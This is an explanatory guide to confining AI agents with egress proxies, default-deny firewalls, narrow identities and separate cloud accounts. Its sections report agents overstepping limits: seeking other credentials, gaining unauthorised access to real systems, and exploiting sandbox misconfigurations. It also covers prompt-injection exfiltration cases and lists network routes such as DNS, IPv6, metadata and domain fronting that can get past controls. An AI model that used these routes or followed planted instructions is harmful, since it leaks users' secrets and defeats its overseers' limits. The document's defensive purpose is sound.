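# Limiting and recording what an AI agent can reach: outbound proxies, restricted identities and separate cloud accounts

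## What an outbound proxy and a separate cloud account each control

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a command line, a web browser or the programming interface (API) of an online service. The model only produces text. Software around it executes the commands in that text and returns the results to the model, and this loop repeats until the task ends. A run is the whole loop from start to finish. Because the commands may include programs the model has just written, nobody can list in advance everything a run will do. But an operator can set up in advance the sandbox (an isolated container or virtual machine) where the code executes, the network around it and the credentials within its reach.

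An outbound, or egress, proxy is a server outside the agent's control that receives requests leaving the agent's sandbox and forwards, changes, refuses and records them. A cloud account is the unit in which a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) groups a customer's machines, data, permissions and bills. Neither can replace the other, because the proxy controls what the agent can contact, while the account and the identities defined in it control what the agent may do to the firm's cloud resources once it has contacted them.

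### The path of one request

When a coding agent issues a tool call to install a software library, the software around the model can inspect the command and refuse it. This is the earliest place for a control, but a weak one, because the command starts an installer that may start further programs. According to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, the application that approved the command cannot see or control such a subprocess. A control on the network is better placed, because all of those programs must use the network to reach anything outside.

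The installer identifies the library's server by name, but it needs a numerical IP address to connect. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates, or resolves, names into addresses. *Secure Domain Name System (DNS) Deployment Guide* (Rose, Liu and Gibson, 2026), written for the US standards institute NIST, treats DNS as a place to enforce policy as well as a source of logs, because whoever runs the lookup service can record each requested name and refuse to resolve it before any connection exists. The lookup is itself a message to outside servers, so the requested name can carry data out even if no connection follows. NVIDIA therefore recommends that operators limit lookups to designated, trusted servers.

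Once it has the address, the installer opens a connection using TCP, the protocol that keeps an ordered stream of bytes between two machines. A firewall can block the connection by address and port number, but this is crude because many unrelated sites share the addresses of the large hosting companies. The two machines then set up Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind the "https" in a web address. The server presents a certificate, a signed proof that it is entitled to its name, and the two machines agree on keys. Anyone in between can then read only scrambled data, apart from the site's name, which the client usually sends unencrypted in a field of its opening message called SNI.

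The installer then sends its request inside the encrypted channel using HTTP, the web's standard protocol. The request has a method (GET fetches something, POST submits something), a path, headers that may include a credential, and sometimes a body. An observer must be able to see the request itself to reliably distinguish downloading a library from uploading a customer database to the same server.

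An egress proxy breaks this path in two. AWS's *Securing Egress Architectures with Network Firewall Proxy* (2025) sets out the order of events for one such product, which is still in public preview and handles only web traffic:

1. The program in the sandbox connects to the proxy and sends a CONNECT request. According to a draft standard of the IETF, the body that publishes the internet's protocols, a classic request of this kind gives only the hostname and port of the target.
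2. The proxy compares the name with its rules. If the rules refuse it, no lookup takes place.
3. Otherwise the proxy looks up the name itself, opens its own connection to the address it gets back, and signals to the program that the way is open.
4. The program sends its HTTP request. The proxy checks it and sends a request of its own to the destination.
5. The response comes back to the proxy, which checks it too before handing it over.

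The sandbox needs no direct route to the internet under this arrangement. It only has to reach the proxy.

How much the proxy can check in the last two steps depends on encryption. If the proxy doesn't decrypt TLS, traffic stays encrypted between the program and the destination, and the proxy can check only the destination's name and address. AWS's *How does Network Firewall Proxy work?* warns that rules about HTTP methods or paths don't match encrypted requests unless the operator has turned on decryption, so a rule that forbids uploads can have no effect on uploads sent over TLS. With TLS inspection, the proxy decrypts the connection, reads it and encrypts it again before sending it to the destination.

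| Where the control sits | What it can read | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The text of the command | The command, but not what its subprocesses do later |
| Name lookup | The requested name and the machine or account behind the request | The lookup |
| Connection | IP address and port | The connection |
| TLS without decryption | The site's name, in most cases | The connection to that site |
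| HTTP after decryption | Method, path and headers | A single operation, such as an upload |
| Response | Status, content type and length | A type of content, such as executable files |
| Destination server | The credential and the requested operation | Whatever the credential's owner has no right to do |

The last row lies beyond the proxy.

### What the agent may do once connected

When the destination server receives the request, it checks who sent it (authentication) and whether that sender is allowed to take the requested action (authorisation). Authentication usually relies on a credential such as a password, key or token. The sender is an identity, meaning a named user or a role that a program can assume, with permissions attached.

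Cloud identities belong to accounts. AWS defines its account as both a container for resources (storage, databases, virtual machines) and a security boundary around them. Permission policies give identities access within an account, but identities in one account can't access another unless someone expressly grants it. Google Cloud's project and Azure's subscription are the nearest equivalents. If a firm keeps its production database in one account and runs an agent in another, the database will by default refuse even well-formed requests from the agent.

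A builder has to decide both what each agent can contact and what it is authorised to do there, because settling one does not settle the other. An agent with an administrator's key can delete the production database through a proxy if the proxy's allowlist (the list of permitted destinations) includes the cloud provider. An agent with no rights in production and no proxy can still post the files it has been given to a public website, because that requires no permission in the firm's account. If a credential leaks, a thief can use it from his own machine without going through the firm's proxy, so the damage depends on the credential's permissions.

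The two questions also overlap at the proxy. All customers of an online service typically reach it through the same domain name, so a rule based on domain names cannot separate the firm's own storage from a stranger's. *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 post by engineers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recommends thinking of an allowlist entry as a grant of capability, because permitting a domain permits every function that an agent can reach through it.

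### Three sources of risk

Anthropic sorts the dangers into three groups by source. The first is user misuse, in which someone directs the agent to do harm, out of malice or carelessness. This includes an engineer who only wants to get round an annoying check. The second is model misbehaviour, which is harmful action that nobody asked for. The third is outside attackers, who may attack the surrounding software by conventional means or use prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or a file in a code repository.

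Most recorded cases of model misbehaviour are undramatic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists several from the company's internal incident log. One agent deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. A third hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other credentials that might work. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour, meaning that the agent pursues the user's goal by means the user would not have approved. The post distinguishes it from honest mistakes, where the agent wrongly takes a shared resource for a disposable one, and from a model pursuing a goal of its own, which Anthropic said at the time it did not see in practice.

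In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. More capable models are not obviously safer. They make fewer plain errors, but Anthropic also finds them better at finding ways around a restriction that nobody thought to rule out.

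A hard limit is useful to someone designing an agent's environment because it works even if they don't know which of the three sources caused a problem. If a credential never enters the sandbox, for example, nothing in the sandbox can send it out.

### Why approval prompts and training do not suffice

Another option is to ask a person to approve the agent's actions. At launch, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could read files freely but needed the user's approval for each write, shell command and network connection. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an approval rate of 97%.

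Such a rate proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless and approving them is correct. The August post has better evidence from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task without knowing which behaviour was being studied. At some point in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have cared less than engineers would about their own machines, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces the prompts. Low stakes are less likely to explain the decline, though, because the stakes were presumably the same throughout each session.

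The product is a classifier, a second model that judges each action before it executes. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, far more than the testers did. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so 110 dangerous commands, about one in ten, would have passed both. In an earlier test on 52 real overeager actions from its employees' own sessions, Anthropic measured a miss rate of 17%, which is a rough figure because the sample was so small. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it.

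Anthropic's other remedy was to make most permission prompts unnecessary. It put Claude Code's commands in a sandbox that lets them read files and write inside the project folder but blocks network access by default. *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), where the figure first appeared, reports that this reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal usage. The figure does not measure harm avoided, but people who see fewer prompts may think harder about each one, and the sandbox's limits apply even if they don't. Anthropic also stresses that such a sandbox must restrict both files and network. An agent with open network access can send out any secret it can read, and an agent with unrestricted file access can use it to escape the sandbox and reach the network.

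Training a model to refuse changes what it tends to do without limiting what it is able to do, but the results are still good. On a prompt injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time when the attacker had a hundred attempts and could adapt. Newer Claude models did better in tests that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, where Anthropic reports that attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average with no further safeguard switched on. However, the testers had tuned those attacks against the older Opus 4.7, so an attacker who tuned them against the newer models might succeed more often. The testers also hid the hostile instruction in material that the agent reads, and did not test what happens when the user types it.

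Anthropic's staff tested that case in a controlled exercise in February 2026. A researcher on the internal red team (employees who play the attacker) sent a colleague what looked like an ordinary request for help, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt read like routine setup instructions, but it included a request to read the file that holds the user's AWS credentials and send its contents to an outside address. The colleague ran it. Anthropic reports that Claude sent the credentials out in 24 of 25 repetitions of the prompt.

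The exercise is good evidence of one weakness in the model's defences. They are designed to catch actions that depart from what the user wants, and here the user had apparently asked for what the model did. The exercise also blurs the line between the three sources of risk, since an outside attacker would have been working through an innocent user and an obedient model. The figure of 24 out of 25 comes from repeating one prompt on a model version that Anthropic does not name, so it is not a general failure rate. One employee fell for the message, which doesn't show how many others would. The model did not pursue any aim of its own. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same, which is plausible, but the exercise did not test it.

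Anthropic concludes that only controls in the environment can be relied on in such a case. It doesn't report repeating the exercise with network controls in place, so the argument rests on how the controls work, but it is a strong one. A default-deny proxy, which refuses every connection not expressly allowed, would have checked the destination's name and blocked the request before any lookup, however innocent the prompt sounded. A limit on which files the agent can read would have stopped the attack a step earlier. If the credentials had got out anyway, the thief could have done little with them if they belonged to an identity with few permissions. All of this assumes that the controls are sound. In Anthropic's experience, the standard isolation software has worked, but the allowlist proxy that its own engineers wrote failed.

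### One firm, three workloads

How tight the controls should be depends on the work. Imagine a firm that runs three kinds of agent.

A firm's coding agent that works on a private repository has to reach the service that hosts the code, a registry of software libraries and the API of the model that drives it. It also needs permission to propose changes to one project. The allowlist can therefore be short and the permissions attached to the agent's identity narrow. The firm's main worry is that source code or a credential will leak through one of the permitted services, perhaps because a downloaded library contains hostile code or text.

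The research agent reads the open web and writes summaries for the firm's analysts. It couldn't do its job if it were limited to a short list of sites, and any page it opens could contain instructions planted by a stranger. The firm can do comparatively little to restrict what this agent contacts, so it has to be strict about what the agent holds. If the agent has no private files or useful credentials, an attacker can steal little through a hostile page.

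The third workload is a cybersecurity evaluation in which the firm measures how well a model can break into computer systems, with its safeguards removed so that refusals do not hide its ability. Anthropic advises special care with such tests because they reward persistence and ingenuity in getting round obstacles, and because evaluators run them many thousands of times, so rare behaviour will turn up. It recommends a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default and a single permitted connection, to the model's own API, with the API keys kept outside the sandbox.

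AWS's *SEC01-BP01 Separate workloads using accounts* strongly recommends separate accounts to limit how far a breach of one workload can spread. It lists putting unrelated workloads with data of different sensitivity in the same account as a common mistake, and running all three in the firm's existing cloud account would be an example.

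## Making the proxy the only way out

A proxy can check only the requests that reach it. To see all the traffic of the firm's coding agent, the operator can either configure the programs in the sandbox to use the proxy or build a network with no other route out.

### Asking and forcing

It is easy to ask programs to use a proxy. By convention, they look for its address in environment variables, which are named settings that a program can read when it starts. simedw notes in *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy* that most software honours these variables, including the download tool curl and the programming kits of OpenAI and Anthropic. But a program can ignore them and open its own network connection, and an agent that can write code can write such a program.

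Tools can also bypass the proxy by accident. INNOQ's *I sandboxed my coding agents. Now I control their network* reports that the Java build tool Gradle had to be given its proxy settings separately. If an operator overlooks a tool like this on a network that allows direct connections, the tool still works, but its traffic never appears in the proxy's log. If the proxy is the only way out, the tool fails with a connection error, and somebody fixes it.

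A voluntary proxy still has some use. Apache Magpie's *egress-gateway* documents a small one for agent tools, which refuses any host not on its list before opening a connection. It will catch an agent that follows a planted instruction using ordinary tools, because those tools obey the proxy variables, but it can't stop a program that ignores them.

Larger systems have the same weakness. Istio is a service mesh, software that places a small proxy next to each program in a large installation and routes traffic through it. Istio's *Egress Gateways* warns that Istio cannot securely force all outgoing traffic through its central gateway, because an attacker who bypasses the small proxy can contact outside services directly. Administrators have to enforce this restriction with something outside Istio, such as a firewall.

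### Building the boundary for the coding agent

simedw builds the forced version with Docker, the common software for running containers, and gVisor, which shields the host's operating system from the code in a container. The design assumes that the sandbox has no special privileges, doesn't share the host's network and cannot change the host's firewall. If any of those assumptions is false, the agent may be able to rewrite the rules that are meant to hold it.

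The operator first removes the default route, the entry that tells a machine where to send traffic when no more specific entry matches the address. Docker's "internal" networks have no default route. The sandbox joins one of these networks, while the proxy joins both that network and a second one with internet access. The sandbox then has no route to outside servers, so its requests can reach them only through the proxy.

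This leaves several smaller gaps. Docker still provides a name-lookup service on an internal network. The sandbox can reach every open port on the proxy's container, not only the one meant for it, and it may reach services on the host. Firewall rules on the host are needed to close these. In simedw's production setup each run gets its own bridge (a virtual network switch) and its own set of rules, which the host applies from top to bottom until one matches. Slightly condensed, they are:

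| Traffic from the sandbox | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Further packets of a connection already accepted | Accept | Speed |
| Traffic between programs inside the sandbox | Accept | Never leaves the sandbox |
| ICMP (ping and network error messages) | Drop | Not needed, and can carry hidden data |
| UDP | Drop | Stops name lookups, among other things |
| New TCP connections above a set rate or number | Drop | Stops floods |
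| TCP to the proxy's address and port | Accept | The only way out |
| Anything else | Log and drop | Default deny |

Linux handles traffic to the host separately from traffic the host forwards, so a separate rule drops everything sent to the host except connections to the proxy's port. simedw also turns off IPv6 and limits the bandwidth of each bridge so that one runaway agent cannot use all of the host's bandwidth.

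The firewall permits only one destination, the proxy. When the firm's developers need another library registry, they add it to the proxy's allowlist, not the firewall's. This makes the firewall easy to audit, since any second entry is either a mistake or an exception that needs strong justification.

The first rule in the table accepts everything that belongs to an open connection, so correcting a bad rule doesn't cut connections that the bad rule already let through. On AWS, an operator can cut them with a network ACL, a filter that applies to a whole subnet and checks each packet separately. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 security group connection tracking*, adding an ACL that blocks traffic in either direction breaks existing connections.

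The sandbox still needs to find the proxy. simedw writes the proxy's name and address into a local file in the sandbox and sets the usual environment variables, purely as a convenience. Some clients, including Claude Code, need an extra setting to indicate that the proxy will look up names for them. simedw's proxy handles only web traffic, so a coding agent that normally fetches its repository over SSH, the encrypted remote-login protocol, has to switch to HTTPS.

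Rules also have to survive a restart. INNOQ's developer ran the coding agent in a virtual machine on a Mac, put the proxy program Squid on the Mac itself and wrote default-deny rules inside the virtual machine. The rules disappeared at every reboot. Making them permanent interfered with Docker, which adds its own rules, so the developer wrote a small service that loads the developer's rules after Docker has started. If loading fails, a flashing warning appears at the command line, but the network stays open and work can continue.

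That arrangement does not fail closed. A colleague suggested cutting the network entirely on failure, but this locked the developer out because the only way into the machine was over that network. Enforcing the rules on the host would avoid this problem, since the host can block the sandbox's outbound traffic while keeping the management connection. A simpler fix is a launcher that starts the agent only after confirming that the rules are in place. Anthropic asks its partners for this kind of check before every cybersecurity evaluation.

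INNOQ's published rules also don't cover traffic forwarded for containers. They filter packets that the virtual machine's own programs send, but Linux treats forwarded packets as a separate category. If an agent may start containers for its tests, the operator has to add the same default-deny rule for forwarded traffic.

### Routes that a default-deny rule can miss

A firewall set to block all outbound traffic can still leave several services reachable. On AWS, the usual firewall is the security group, a set of rules attached to a virtual machine. Its default outbound rule allows all traffic, so an operator who wants to deny traffic by default has to change it. Even then, according to AWS, security groups do not filter some traffic, including name lookups through Amazon's own DNS, requests for instance metadata, and clock synchronisation. The operator therefore has to check each possible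 route separately.

Nothing in the sandbox should be able to resolve an outside name, and the proxy should do all the resolving. With Docker, blocking DNS traffic at the bridge is not enough, because Docker's lookup service has an address inside the container and a query to it need not cross the bridge as ordinary DNS traffic. simedw therefore removes the resolver as well as dropping the traffic. Leaving resolution to the proxy also lets it check the address behind a permitted name before it connects. On AWS, an operator can filter queries to Amazon's resolver with a separate product, Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall.

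This gap is common. INNOQ's rules leave DNS open to any server, which the developer acknowledges and plans to tighten. The security firm BeyondTrust (2026) found that an AWS service for running agents' code still allowed DNS lookups in a mode that AWS had originally advertised as completely isolated. AWS had closed that route by BeyondTrust's update of 22 April. If a lookup of an outside name from within the sandbox returns an address, the gap is still open. A failed web request doesn't show that the gap is closed, because the lookup before it may have worked.

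The internet uses two address systems, IPv4 and IPv6, and the classic Linux firewall has separate rules for each, so IPv4 rules don't affect IPv6 traffic. The operator can disable IPv6 on the sandbox's network, as simedw does, or use rules that cover both systems, as INNOQ's do. If the operator does neither, a site that has both kinds of address will be unreachable over IPv4 but still load over IPv6. Tests that use only IPv4 addresses won't detect this.

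**UDP-based protocols.** UDP sends single messages without first setting up a connection. DNS mostly uses it, and so does HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's protocol. HTTP/3 traffic can bypass a proxy built for the older, TCP-based versions. Dropping all UDP is the right setting for the coding agent, because its tools will normally fall back to TCP. If a UDP route is left open, web pages can load in the sandbox with no matching entry in the proxy's log. ICMP should be dropped too, because its messages can also carry data.

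A virtual machine in the cloud can request information about itself from a fixed metadata address, 169.254.169.254. On AWS, the response can include temporary credentials for the machine's role, and simedw warns that if the role has too many permissions, one such request can lead to control of the whole account. Security groups do not filter this traffic, so it has to be blocked on the machine itself. AWS's *Limit access to the Instance Metadata Service* describes local firewall rules that do this, including a Windows rule that blocks every metadata request from one user's processes.

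In simedw's design, the host's default-deny rule already blocks the metadata address. The proxy must refuse requests for it too, or the sandbox could reach it through the proxy. Amazon's container service has a separate metadata endpoint, which security groups also don't filter. If a request from inside the sandbox to one of these addresses gets any response from the service, even an error message, the route is open.

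**The host's own services.** The host has an address on the sandbox's bridge, and programs such as a database or an administration page may be listening there. Rules for traffic that passes through the host don't apply to traffic addressed to the host itself, which is why simedw's setup has a separate rule for it. Without that rule, every outside connection fails as it should, but a connection to the host's bridge address succeeds.

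Kubernetes runs containers across many machines in groups called pods, whose containers share a network address. Its standard controls, called network policies, define which traffic a pod may send and receive. But according to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, traffic between a pod and the machine it runs on is always allowed, whatever the addresses, so the host needs its own firewall to close this route.

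**Other sandboxes.** If two runs share a network, one agent can contact anything the other has started, and a compromised run can attack the others. Giving each run its own bridge network prevents this. On Kubernetes, the operator has to write network policies that isolate the runs and make sure a network plugin enforces them. Tigera's *Get started with Kubernetes network policy* explains that Kubernetes can't enforce policies without such a plugin. If the plugin is missing or unsuitable, a policy can look correct in a review but block nothing, which a test connection from one sandbox to another will reveal. Even on separate networks, two runs can still exchange data through a service that both are allowed to use.

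Many agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside software. Each MCP server is a separate program that may open its own connections. GitHub says the firewall for its Copilot coding agent applies only to processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool, so it doesn't cover MCP servers or the setup steps that customers configure to prepare the environment. GitHub also says that sophisticated attacks may get past the firewall and that customers should not treat it as comprehensive.

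In its desktop product Claude Cowork, Anthropic moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine that confines the agent's code. Inside it, the servers were harder to audit and broke when the virtual machine was updated, and some needed databases on the user's computer. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which ones to allow. This is a reasonable choice for a desktop product, but it means the virtual machine's network rules don't apply to those servers.

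The stricter setting for the firm's coding agent runs each local tool server in its own sandbox behind the same proxy. A remote server, which another company hosts, can't be confined this way. The proxy handles the agent's call to the remote server but not the connections that server then makes, so the firm should list the server as a permitted destination, along with everything it can do. If a tool returns fresh web content and the proxy's log shows no request for it, that is a sign the tool is unconfined.

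### Where to put the proxy

The proxy can run on the host and serve all the sandboxes there, run beside each sandbox, or run at a central gateway for a whole cluster of machines.

| Place | Speed | Attribution to a run | If an agent takes over its sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the host | Short path; already running when a sandbox starts | By the bridge a request arrives on, plus a token | Proxy and firewall still hold, unless the agent takes the host too |
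| Beside the sandbox | Short path, but one more program to start per run | Simple, because each proxy serves one run | Holds if the proxy has its own container and an outside firewall forces traffic to it |
| Central gateway | Longest path, shared with other machines | Requires an identity on every request | Still holds if the agent also takes over the host |

Speed should rarely be the deciding factor. A coding agent waits seconds for its model to respond, so one extra step inside the same data centre is unlikely to be noticeable. Starting a new proxy for every run can matter more for a firm with thousands of short runs. simedw avoids this with a single proxy process that listens on a different address for each sandbox's bridge and keeps running as sandboxes come and go. For a central gateway, the concern is capacity. Google Cloud's *Best Practices for using Cloud Service Mesh egress gateways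 on GKE clusters* describes gateways on dedicated machines, with software that adds or removes copies of the gateway as traffic changes.

INNOQ's Squid proxy accepts requests from the Mac's own internal address, because the virtual machine's traffic appears to come from there. The source address in the log therefore doesn't show whether a request came from the agent or from another program on the Mac that uses the proxy. This is tolerable for one developer with one sandbox, but a firm with many runs needs a more reliable way to attribute requests.

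simedw gives each run a short-lived signed token that states which customer the run belongs to and what it may do. The sandbox sends the token with each request for a connection, and the proxy verifies it. The agent can read its token, so in principle it could pass it to another run. A proxy that accepts a token only from the bridge of the run it was issued for would close that gap, at almost no cost.

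The last column of the table should matter most, because an agent that gains administrator rights (root) inside its sandbox can undo anything that the sandbox's own operating system enforces. Anthropic reports that only two of the six main isolation mechanisms in Claude Cowork's virtual machine are enforced from outside and would survive such a takeover, so counting controls can mislead. During the July 2026 intrusion at the AI platform Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents had root on the machine around its sandbox, and the outbound controls still blocked it until it found a way through a permitted internal service.

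The one good reason to put a proxy inside the sandbox is to make checks that need information available only there. Anthropic runs one inside Cowork's virtual machine for traffic to its own API, because its servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other API clients. The session a request came from can be identified only inside the virtual machine. The proxy lets through requests that carry that session's token and rejects those with someone else's key. This check is useful, but an agent with root in the virtual machine could remove the proxy, so it cannot be the boundary.

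For the firm's coding agent, a sensible arrangement is a shared proxy on the host and a firewall at the edge of the cluster that accepts outbound traffic only from the proxies. The proxy can match each request to the run that made it, and the firewall remains in place if the host is compromised.

When the proxy is the only way out, its faults stop all work. This is correct behaviour, but the agent must receive an error rather than wait forever. simedw found that Linux by default takes about two hours to detect a connection that has silently died, and does so only if keepalive checks are on. The proxy now turns keepalive on for every outbound connection and detects a dead one in about fifteen seconds. It also sends an explicit error when a model's streamed response breaks off partway, because Anthropic's SDK otherwise hangs. This reliability affects security indirectly, since engineers have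 a reason to bypass a proxy that often freezes.

### Two layers that fail separately

In August 2026 Anthropic admitted that its cybersecurity evaluations had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. When an outside partner's environment was mistakenly left open to the internet, no other layer blocked the traffic. Anthropic also reports that its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, one of the results of a security effort that began in April, mostly before the incidents came to light. This rule could not have prevented the incidents, because it protects only work on Anthropic's clusters and the evaluations ran on someone else's.

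OpenAI's plan, also from August 2026, explicitly requires two layers of network controls for high-risk or untrusted code. The code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, with one set of controls at the sandbox and an independent set at the cluster level. Further controls are meant to prevent a workload, or a service that an agent has compromised, from changing its own network boundary or creating new outbound paths. OpenAI describes parts of this as still under way, so the plan is better evidence of what the company thinks is necessary than of what works.

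An agent that has defeated the sandbox's controls can often keep the access it has gained while it looks for a weakness in the cluster's controls. OpenAI's argument that agents must get round several independent controls simultaneously is therefore slightly too strong. The second layer still delays the agent, and the delay is most useful if breaching the first layer raises an alarm.

A second layer helps more if it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose, for illustration, that a sandbox's firewall is wrongly open in 2% of runs, which exposes 200 runs out of 10,000. If a cluster firewall is also wrongly open in 2% of runs, but for unrelated reasons, both are open in 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of runs. That cuts the number of exposed runs from 200 to 4, a factor of fifty.

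Suppose instead that one template configures both firewalls, and that a fault in the template opens both in 1% of runs. Each firewall is still open in 2% of runs overall, so each must also fail for reasons of its own in about 1.01% of the remaining runs. The chance that both are open is now

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0101² ≈ 0.0101

or about 101 runs in 10,000. The second firewall has only halved the exposure, although it is exactly as reliable as before. If the engineers eliminated every separate fault in both firewalls, 100 runs would still be exposed. And if all the failures came from the template, the second firewall would achieve nothing.

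Real exposure could be worse than such a calculation suggests, because agents look for openings. Anthropic reviewed its recent internal evaluations and found that its models had used various sandbox misconfigurations, though none of these incidents compromised systems outside the sandbox. A faulty template also tends to affect many runs at once, giving a persistent agent many chances to find the same flaw.

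Besides being different products, independent layers should run on different machines, so that one takeover doesn't remove both, and should get their rules from different sources. AWS suggests adding network ACLs with rules similar to those of the security groups, and notes that such an ACL still protects the subnet if someone launches a machine without the correct security group. But an operator who copies the security group's rules into the ACL also copies any mistakes in them. Similarly, if both firewalls ignore IPv6, IPv6 traffic passes through unfiltered.

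Administrative rights are the easiest shared cause to overlook. If one credential can edit both layers, whoever obtains it can open both. The agent's identity should not have permission to change firewall rules, routes or network policies, or to create public load balancers, which pass traffic from the internet to internal machines. OpenAI added controls against creating these load balancers in its research environment. The credentials of shared services need the same limits, because an agent that compromises a service gains its rights. An operator can test the result on a spare machine by switching off the sandbox's firewall and checking that the cluster's firewall still refuses the connection, then switching the cluster's firewall off and the sandbox's back on and checking again.

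## Choosing what the proxy checks

Once all traffic has to pass through the proxy, the operator must decide how closely the proxy examines it. There are four levels, and each requires more resources than the one before it but allows narrower rules.

| Level | What the proxy can read | What it can refuse | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address | IP address and port | Connections to internal networks or unlisted machines | Which of several sites at one address the program wants | Low, but address lists go out of date |
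| Domain name | The name the program asks for | Connections to unlisted sites | Everything the program does at a listed site | Low |
| Method and path | The operation, its target and the headers | A single operation, such as an upload | Data hidden inside a permitted request | Decryption, and separate rules for each service |
| Full content | The bodies of requests and responses | A code change sent to the wrong branch, or a forbidden type of file | Data that the agent has disguised | Delay, false alarms and custody of sensitive data |

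Address rules suit servers that the firm runs, because the firm controls their addresses. They work badly for outside services, which change addresses and share them with unrelated services. But the proxy should still check the address that each permitted domain name resolves to, and refuse any that belongs to the firm's internal network. Otherwise, whoever controls a permitted domain could point it at an internal machine.

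Agent products usually use domain rules, but these rely on a domain name supplied by the program in the sandbox. Anthropic warns that the proxy in its open-source sandbox trusts this name without decrypting the traffic, so code in the sandbox may be able to reach unlisted hosts by domain fronting. In domain fronting, the visible name belongs to a permitted site, while the encrypted request is for another site at the same hosting company. A proxy can catch the mismatch only if it decrypts the request and compares the two names.

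After decrypting a request, the proxy can apply different rules to different operations. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) introduces a proxy that customers can program, and one of its examples allows GET requests but logs and refuses all others. This stops ordinary uploads, but a GET request can still carry data out in its web address, and a few hundred characters are enough for a password or an access key.

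Full content checks come in two kinds. One looks for known bad material, such as text in the format of a credential, and an agent can evade it by encoding or encrypting the text first. The malicious prompt in Anthropic's February 2026 exercise contained an instruction to do this before sending out the AWS credentials. The other kind accepts only what matches a known good form. For example, when Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, its traffic to the code host goes through an Anthropic service that checks that the agent is sending changes only to its configured branch. The second kind is much harder to evade, but someone has to write a separate check for each service.

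Content checks can also cover the results of tool calls. Anthropic has proxies that can inspect these results for planted instructions before the model reads them, and suggests that a small, fast model can do this. Anthropic accepts the added delay because once planted text has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

### Data leaving through an approved domain

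A domain rule can miss a lot, as an attack on Anthropic's desktop product Claude Cowork shows. By default, Cowork limits outbound web traffic to a list of approved domains, which has to include Anthropic's own API because the product cannot work without it. In *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (14 January 2026), Willison drew attention to an attack that the security firm PromptArmor had built around this entry.

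The attack needed a malicious file in the folder that the user had shared with Claude. The file contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the attacker's key to upload them through the file storage function of Anthropic's API. The proxy allowed the request because that API was on its list of permitted destinations. The files reached the attacker's account even though the agent had not broken out of the virtual machine or contacted a forbidden site.

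Two days later, Apostol (2026) described this in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* as an unfixed Claude bug that extended to the newly released Cowork. Apostol also reported that Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and was updating Cowork's virtual machine.

This attack led Anthropic to think of an allowlist entry as permission to use every function behind the domain, instead of as a safe destination. Allowing Anthropic's API had also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account, including a stranger's. The same applies to any service where outsiders can open accounts, such as file storage, code hosting, messaging or online forms.

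The fix was the session-token check inside Cowork's virtual machine, where a second proxy decrypts traffic to Anthropic's API and rejects any request with an attacker's key, even if the rest of the request looks normal. A rule on method and path would have worked less well, because it could have blocked all uploads but could not have told an upload to the user's account from one to the attacker's. Only the credential differs between them. The new proxy also closes a less obvious route by blocking headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere on the agent's behalf.

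The case only weakly supports Anthropic's conclusion that custom-built security components are weaker than established ones. The proxy correctly applied a faulty rule, and a standard product with the same domain rule would have allowed the same upload. The fix is also another custom component. A better lesson is that a rule for a shared service should check the account as well as the domain.

Anthropic could make this fix easily because it issues the tokens and runs the API. A firm using another company's service can get a similar result if its proxy discards any credential the sandbox sends and adds the firm's own, a technique called credential injection. In both cases the proxy has to read the request.

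### How TLS inspection works

To read traffic that TLS encrypts, the operator has to change which certificates the program trusts. Programs normally accept a site's certificate if a recognised certificate authority has signed it, and they keep the list of recognised authorities in a trust store. Inspection adds one more authority to that list:

1. The operator creates a private certificate authority, which consists of a secret signing key and a matching public certificate. The key stays with the proxy, outside the sandbox. The certificate goes into the sandbox's trust store.
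2. A program in the sandbox asks the proxy for a connection to a site. The proxy checks the name against its rules.
3. The proxy opens its own TLS connection to the site and verifies the site's real certificate against the public authorities.
4. The proxy creates a substitute certificate for the same name, signs it with the private key and presents it to the program.
5. The program finds the private authority in its trust store and accepts the substitute. There are now two encrypted connections with separate keys, one on each side of the proxy.
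6. The proxy decrypts each request, checks it, and encrypts it again for the site. Responses go through the same process in reverse.

The program can no longer verify the real site, because it receives only the substitute certificate. If the proxy skips the verification in step 3, an impostor between the proxy and the site can read and alter everything without the program noticing.

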